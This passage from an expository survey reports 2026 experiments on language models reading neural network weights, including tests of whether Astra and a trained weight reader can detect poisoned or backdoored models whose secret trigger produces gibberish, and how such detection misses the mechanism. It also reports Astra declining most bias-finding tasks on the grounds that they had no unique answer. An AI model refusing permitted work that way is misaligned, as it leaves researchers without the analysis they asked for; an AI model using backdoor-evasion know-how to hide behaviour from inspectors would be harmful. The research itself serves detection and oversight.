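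Someone who wants to deceive people reading the weights can choose a network that is hard to interpret, and cryptographic constructions can hide a behaviour from anyone who inspects the weights.

### Which questions are about the weights

These limits apply to different questions:

| Question | What a reader needs |
|---|---|
| What does the network output for this input? | The weights |
| Is there any input in this range that makes it fail a stated test? | The weights, and possibly an infeasible amount of computing |
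| How often will it be wrong? | The weights, the inputs that occur and the right answers |
| What does output 4 stand for? | The weights, the format of the inputs and knowledge of the subject |
| Is this step a sound way of doing the task? | A description of the step, and knowledge of the task and its usual inputs |

A network's weights sometimes hold evidence of its training history. The nine weights of the network that finds a maximum don't show whether a person or a training program chose them. But Claude correctly inferred that one of Ahmed's networks had stopped after about three training updates. In the software Ahmed used, a normalization layer's stored variance starts at 1, and each update keeps 90% of the old value and adds 10% of the new measurement. If the measurements are small, three updates leave about 0.9³, or 0.73, and Claude found values near that. The inference depends on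 knowing the software's default settings, which are not in the weights. *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (2026) tests such questions on language models, including which data a model was fine-tuned on and whether it was merged from others.

A reader of the weights also has to notice when they can't provide what is asked. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) found that the best AI agents could read small networks but could not tell an impossible change to the weights from a difficult one.

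Developers could answer some of these questions with little effort by publishing the names of the outputs and a sample of typical inputs with the weights. A very small sample may not help, though. In one WEBench task, Astra had to work out which output a classifier favoured for each of eight breeds after the researchers mixed up some of its training labels. It succeeded on seven of ten networks with no photographs, three with one photograph per breed, and six with eight per breed. The differences could be due to chance, but Astra seems to have failed when it relied on a few noisy measurements instead of the rule it had been given about how the labels were mixed.

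## Language models as readers of weights

A machine might read weights that would take a person thousands of years to read. In the WEBench tests, GPT-6 Astra could write programs to analyse the weights it received. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a report from MIT by Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), suggests that Astra can sometimes analyse weights without programs. The researchers pasted the weights of small networks into a prompt as plain text and asked Astra what the networks did. They judged its ability to be "well past what we'd expect from humans or conventional algorithms". Within days, other researchers repeated and extended the experiments and found a real but narrower ability.

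### Naming a game from 17,253 weights

In the best-known experiment, each network plays a simplified version of a classic video game (Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man or Freeway). It receives the 10 × 10 board as five grids, called channels, which mark the player's position, moving objects, rewards, obstacles and the previous frame. Each of the 500 inputs connects to 32 neurons, so 16,000 of the network's 17,253 weights are in its first layer.

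Willison (2026) quotes the prompt in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*. The prompt asked which game the network had learned, without listing candidates, and told Astra that it had no tools and could reply only once. Astra named all four games correctly and was 99% confident about Breakout. According to Maier, it reasoned that the player in Breakout must be a paddle because the player's weights lie along the bottom row.

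Three other networks draw a circle, a square and a triangle, and Astra also named these shapes. Maier points out that the last layer of such a network connects directly to the pixels, so its weights are already close to a picture. Astra drew all three shapes as outlines, although the networks produce filled ones.

Astra worked under different conditions in the experiments on larger networks. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, lists what each experiment allowed. These are the ones that involved existing networks:

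| Task | Weights | What Astra had besides the weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game | 17,253 | Nothing | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shape | 24,000 | Nothing | 3 of 3 |
| Repair a network that fails to drive a car over an obstacle | 172,000 | A recording of one failure | Success rate rose from 0% to 100% |
| Name a small language model's training language and copying heads | 7.2 million | Python | 3 of 3 |
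| Tell which of two language models flatters its users | 270 million | Python | Failed |
| The same | 270 million | Python, and attention patterns on up to 16 texts | 3 of 3 |
| Improve a language model's mathematics | 800 million | Python, and 50 runs on batches of practice problems | Score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% |

Honnibal objects that the report's summary presents all this as one ability. Its headline result is the improvement in mathematics. The language model tended to repeat itself until it ran out of space, and Astra achieved the improvement by finding and removing a direction in the weights that contributed to this, not by looking at raw numbers. *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) describes how a competent researcher would do the same job by comparing texts that loop with texts that don't, finding the weights responsible and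 reducing them. Astra's edit was useful, but it is stronger evidence of skill at running experiments than at reading weights.

The result on copying heads is better evidence that a language model can find a mechanism in trained weights. When a passage repeats, a copying head finds what came next the first time and helps the model predict it again. Astra looked for these heads by multiplying weight matrices, a method that was already published but not included in its prompt. In all three models, the heads it listed exactly matched those identified by measurement.

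*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated this test with Claude Opus 5.5 and new networks. Claude named the measured copying head in all 15 runs, though it often named other heads too. It also identified the flattering language model in all 6 runs without seeing attention patterns, a task Astra had failed. Claude had the models' vocabulary and embeddings, so the two results may not be comparable.

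### Layout without mechanics

Goworek and colleagues gave the four game networks to Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 three times each, and both named the game every time. When the researchers shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix, both models did no better than chance. The answers therefore came from the arrangement of the weights and not just the wording of the prompt.

A person can also see much of that arrangement. Goedecke measured the overall size of the 32 weights leaving each input by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. He then plotted the results for each position on the board as a heatmap, using three lines of code. The Breakout paddle appears as a horizontal line at the bottom, and the Pac-Man channels show the maze.

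Goworek and colleagues explain why this works. If the player never visits a square, the input for that square is always zero, so training never adjusts the weights on that input, and they keep their small initial values. The heatmap is therefore close to a record of where each kind of object appeared during training. Astra's estimate of all this without a calculator is impressive arithmetic, but it is far from following the network's decisions.

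A separate test suggests how Astra might do it. In *What Did Astra See?*, Eam and Skye (2026) gave Astra a picture's colour values as a long list of numbers, without the picture's width. Astra guessed that the picture was a playing card, probably the jack of spades, and guessed the same when they changed the width to 94 pixels. Astra seems able to recover a two-dimensional layout from a list, though the picture came from Wikipedia and may have been familiar.

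Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three more games to test whether Astra could read more than layout. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which moles pop up in nine holes and the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the "do nothing" action. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs, but wrongly described the player as collecting a mole by stepping on it. In an earlier network that had learned to use only six of the holes, Astra found exactly those six.

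In the second game, an asteroid falls towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra correctly described a player who moves down and sideways past moving hazards towards a target on the bottom row. It never identified the target as the source of the hazards, and it called the game Frogger every time. The third was a shooting game with the player confined to the middle row. In one of three runs, Astra inferred that "up" and "down" must do something other than move the player, such as shoot, because they had strong weights even though the player never moved up or down. It did not infer this in the other two runs.

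The ability is recent and still uneven. Goworek and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks, while Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, got 28 of 29 right. Willison ran a much smaller model, Qwen 3.8 27B, on his laptop, and it named three of the games after 46 to 65 minutes each. When Goworek and colleagues tested Qwen repeatedly, it was right in 50 of 132 runs, compared with 17 of 116 on shuffled weights.

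### Answers from memory

Kundu's experiments make it easier to see when an answer comes from the weights. In one, the networks played Atari games using the console's memory, 128 numbers with no spatial layout. Claude named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts. For Pong and Breakout, it found which memory locations had unusually large weights, and its findings matched the measurements. It then named the game by recalling what those locations store. It had no memory map that fitted Ms. Pac-Man, and got that game wrong all five times.

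Another experiment used networks trained on four standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole. Kundu added unused inputs and outputs to give all the networks the same shape, but that was already the normal shape for LunarLander, one of the four tasks. Claude answered LunarLander in 26 of 28 attempts.

Kundu then tried a different shape, which happened to match another benchmark. Claude wrongly named that benchmark in 21 of 28 attempts, and none of those replies mentioned unused inputs. The other seven replies did mention them, and all seven were correct. In one, Claude reasoned that training never changes the weights of an unused input, counted six inputs whose weights had changed, and concluded that the task was Acrobot, which has six inputs. Claude could therefore use the evidence in the weights, but it usually relied on the shape alone.

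Claude showed the same habit when asked which language each of the three small language models had learned. It answered "English" all 15 times, although one model had learned Python and another Japanese in Roman letters. It did recognise all ten untrained networks as untrained.

### Finding a poisoned model without finding the poison

Safety researchers want to detect hidden behaviour that ordinary tests miss. Goworek and colleagues trained language models with 190 million parameters and poisoned some of them so that a secret keyword would make them produce gibberish. They gave Astra a clean model and a poisoned model, told it that one was poisoned, and let it read the files but not run code.

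Astra picked the right model in all 10 runs when the poison was part of training from the start. When the researchers added the poison in a short extra stage at the end, Astra was right in 7 of 10 runs. Random guessing would do at least that well about 17% of the time. The first case was probably easier because the two models came from separate training runs and so differed in many ways.

Astra never found the keyword or described the gibberish. In the first task, it noticed that some rarely used tokens had trained weights in only one of the models, and mistook them for the trigger. Those tokens probably came from the gibberish, which used tokens from the whole vocabulary. In the second task, it usually concluded, wrongly, that the model had learned to stop early.

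The researchers also tested adapters for a finished model. Astra distinguished a malicious personality, such as a scammer, from a harmless one in 23 of 32 cases. With adapters that misbehaved only after a keyword, it scored 13 and 17 out of 32 at two reasoning settings, no better than guessing. Noticing that a file looks unusual helps investigators decide what to examine, but it falls far short of working out what the file does.

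### A controlled test of size

Size is a problem for language models too. Kundu measured between 2.6 and 4.6 tokens per weight, depending on how the prompt prints the numbers. At the lower rate, the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3 would take up more than 7 trillion tokens. But the game networks and the language models differed in much more than size, so comparing them can't show at what size reading starts to fail.

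Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, varied the size of the networks while keeping the task nearly the same. They simulated records of 20,000 patients with bleeding around the brain and trained networks to predict who would die within a month. Ten inputs were clinical facts such as age. The other ten were laboratory values with neutral names, so medical knowledge couldn't help Astra guess their effects.

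The researchers planted a relationship in most of the datasets. They worked in log-odds, a scale on which adding a fixed amount multiplies the odds of death by a fixed factor. One relationship was a threshold, which added

0.9 × max(l₃ − 6, 0),

where l₃ is the third laboratory value. Nothing happens up to 6, but a value of 9 adds 2.7 and so multiplies the odds by about 15. The other was an interaction, which added

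1.6 × σ(l₅) × σ(l₈), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−2(x − 5))).

The curve σ rises from nearly 0 at x = 2 to nearly 1 at x = 8, so the risk increases only when both values are high. The controls were other networks trained on data with no planted relationship.

Astra had to explain each network and write a short formula that reproduced its predictions. Liu and Yang counted a relationship as recovered if it had the right direction in the formula and at least half the strength that it had in the network. These are the results under the standard one-sentence instruction without tools, and with a calculator:

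| Weights | Recovered without tools | Recovered with a calculator |
|---|---|---|
| 353 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| 1,217 | 5 of 6 | Not tested |
| 2,817 | Not tested | 6 of 6 |
| 3,457 | 4 of 6 | 12 of 12 |
| 11,009 | Not tested | 6 of 6 |
| 38,401 | Not tested | 12 of 12 |

The score of 4 out of 6 overstates how well Astra did at 3,457 weights. Its estimates of the interaction ranged from zero to 2.39 times the real strength. For one control network of that size, Astra's formula was less accurate than predicting the average for every patient.

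Astra's replies show what went wrong. It planned to calculate the network's predictions for many patients, but each prediction takes more than 3,000 multiplications, and it couldn't carry out that many. Instead, it calculated the network's slope at one typical patient and extended it as a straight line. The slope was correct, but a straight line can't represent an interaction.

The planted formula shows how large the error can be. When both laboratory values are 5, the slope for each is 0.4. A straight line with these slopes predicts that raising l₅ from 2 to 8 adds 2.4, whatever the value of l₈. If l₈ stays at 2, the true increase is less than 0.01.

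For small networks, Astra seems to work out the function instead of recognising patterns in the numbers. Liu and Yang reordered the hidden neurons of two networks with 105 weights and reversed the signs of half of them without changing any prediction. Astra still found the same relationships, with almost the same strengths.

### A calculator, with or without the weights

With the calculator, which ran only numerical code, Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs and reported no false relationships in 21 runs on control networks. The median run took 13 minutes. Performance did not decline with network size, so the limit at a few thousand weights came from Astra doing the arithmetic unaided.

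Liu and Yang also tried a version of the calculator that hid the weights but let Astra get the network's prediction for any patient it chose. Astra did just as well, with estimated strengths between 0.97 and 1.10 times the real ones. For this task, reading the weights had no advantage over experimenting on the network.

The same was true when the researchers trained a network on biased records. They had lowered the recorded risk for women farmers over 65, about 4% of the patients, to imitate deaths that go unrecorded. With the calculator, Astra found this group in all six runs, including three without the weights. A script that searched combinations of patient characteristics also found the group, in under a second, but set the age limit at 70. Liu and Yang wrote the script knowing what kind of group to look for, whereas Astra designed its own search.

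These networks are unusually easy to study from their inputs and outputs alone because they have at most 20 inputs, their predictions change smoothly, and the planted relationships affect many patients. Random testing, by contrast, would almost never find a keyword that makes a language model produce gibberish. The result therefore shows only that access to weights is unnecessary when experiments can cover the inputs well.

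The 39 successes are also limited as evidence about reading weights as steps. Astra's formulas describe how the predictions depend on the inputs, but not how the neurons produce those predictions, which Astra couldn't have found out from predictions alone.

Under the standard instruction and without tools, Astra declined 17 of 21 tasks that involved finding or repairing a bias, often on the grounds that the question had no unique answer. After the researchers added an instruction to choose a sensible interpretation and continue, it declined none of 24. A refusal in such a test is therefore weak evidence that the model cannot do the task.

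### Training a model to read weights

Astra and Claude are general-purpose models. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained a smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, specifically to read weights. Its first task was to predict a tiny transformer's output from the transformer's weights and an input. Each training step used a different transformer, so the model had to learn the calculation instead of memorising particular networks.

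The basic operation multiplies two lists of numbers item by item and adds up the products. The reader did no better than chance at this for about 2,000 training steps, then its accuracy rose quickly to about 92%. But when it had to simulate a whole layer of neurons in a single forward pass, its accuracy stopped improving at 45%.

This happened because the reader had apparently learned a shortcut, using only the layer's input and ignoring its weights. The shortcut is possible because each layer only adds its result to the residual stream, so the output resembles the input. A classifier that used only the input scored 45.1%.

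Kabra and colleagues then split the calculation into steps:

1. The reader multiplies the current values by one weight matrix.
2. Ordinary code applies the non-linear function or rescales the values.
3. The result goes back to the reader for the next matrix, five times in all.

Accuracy on new transformers rose to 99%. The reader had access to all the weights in both versions, so the difficulty was combining several operations without writing down intermediate results. Liu and Yang's calculator helped Astra with much the same problem.

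A simulator gives the same output as running the transformer, so it doesn't explain anything. In a second experiment, Kabra and colleagues trained the reader to answer questions about weights, such as whether a network had dead neurons. The networks used in training had deliberate faults but no backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a trigger). The researchers then tested whether the reader's answers would reveal backdoors anyway.

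On the main type of backdoor, the reader gave a backdoored network a more suspicious score than a clean one 93% of the time. Across four types, including some designed to avoid detection, the figure was 81%. Simple statistical tests did better on some types but failed badly on others.

At the setting that caught 94% of the main type, the reader also flagged 20% of clean networks. If one network in a hundred had a backdoor, only about one flag in 22 would be correct. The transformers had only about 2,000 parameters, and the researchers expect the method to need too much compute beyond a few million. Like Astra with the poisoned language models, the reader detects signs that often accompany a backdoor rather than the backdoor's mechanism.

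### What a person gains

A language model can save a person a great deal of searching by deciding what to calculate, running the calculations and reporting the result in a page. Goworek and colleagues note that interpretability tools already produce far more output than anyone can inspect, so even a reader that is no better than a person could help. Marasini and colleagues found that agents that could run code but not the network itself scored between 0.47 and 0.93 out of 1 on ten reading tasks, depending on the model.

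Someone still has to check the language model's report, which is easier when the report is a formula or a program, because a computer can compare its predictions with the network's. A label such as "this part detects ears" is harder to test and can sound right even when it is wrong.

In Ahmed's example of a network that distinguishes cats from dogs, Claude looked at 10 of the 78 neurons in the last hidden layer and found that the evidence for each class was strongest in the top row of the picture and weakened towards the bottom. It took this as a sign of "heads and ears". Across all 78 neurons, the evidence was strongest in the second row, so the pattern it had explained didn't hold for the whole layer. In the network trained on satellite images, Claude connected an output with birds partly because it thought a feature responded more to blue, but the feature was less active on bluer images.

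A person who judged these explanations only by whether they made sense would accept them, because heads tend to be near the top of a picture and birds are often photographed against the sky. Even when a step is reasonable, we therefore still need to show that the network takes it.

A language model's stated confidence only sometimes indicates whether its answer is right. In Kundu's Atari test, Claude's confidence averaged 71% when it was right and 23% when it was wrong. But it was about 82% confident in its wrong LunarLander answers, and in Ahmed's tests it was 80–85% confident that networks trained on Japanese characters had learned handwritten digits.

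A correct description can also mislead. Liu and Yang's control networks had no planted relationships, but Astra listed three to eight unexpected ones in each run with the calculator. These were small, real irregularities that the networks had learned in training, and Astra gave their sizes correctly. A doctor who ignored the sizes might take them for medical discoveries. Some irregularities appeared in three networks trained on different samples of the same data, so agreement between networks doesn't prove that a relationship exists in patients.

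### Estimating behaviour without an explanation

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center want to use a network's weights without anyone having to understand them. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the goal as a program that takes the weights and a description of the likely inputs, and estimates a quantity such as the probability of a catastrophic failure. Developers could then train the network to lower that estimate.

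The usual way to estimate how often a network does something is to run it on many random inputs and count. This works poorly for rare events, since a failure that occurs once in a million inputs will probably not appear in a thousand tests. Winer's rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Astra relied on that assumption in its experiments with the calculator whenever it drew conclusions from a sample of patients.

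For some input distributions, we can calculate a neuron's average output from its weights instead of sampling test inputs. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(3x + 4y), where x and y are independent and each follows a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. Then 3x + 4y also follows a bell curve with average 0, and its standard deviation is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The average ReLU output for such an input is the standard deviation divided by √(2π), which is about 2.0 here.

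Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, extend the idea to networks with several layers:

1. Start with the averages of the inputs and how they vary together.
2. Use each weight matrix to calculate the same quantities for the weighted sums.
3. Estimate how the non-linear function changes them.
4. Repeat until the last layer, and report the average output.

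After the first layer, the values no longer follow an exact bell curve. More accurate versions of the method also track numbers that measure this departure, which takes more computing. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions outperformed sampling with the same amount of computing, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Their advantage grew as the event became rarer.

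The networks in these tests had random weights, and the inputs followed a simple distribution. Training gives weights a structure that such estimates could miss. Winer says the plan still needs ways to detect that structure as it forms, pass it to the estimator, and handle real inputs, such as the messages people send to a chatbot. It also needs a mathematical definition of good behaviour.

Winer doesn't think examining one neuron at a time would be enough, because harmless parts can interact to produce dangerous behaviour. He wants to break the calculation into simple pieces whose errors are unrelated, so that the errors can't add up to a large mistake. These pieces need not correspond to anything a person would call a step in the task.

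If this worked, people would get a trustworthy number, but they still wouldn't know how the network reaches its answers. Winer also lists an optional tool that would come closer to judging the reasoning by determining whether a model's outputs look good "for the right reasons".
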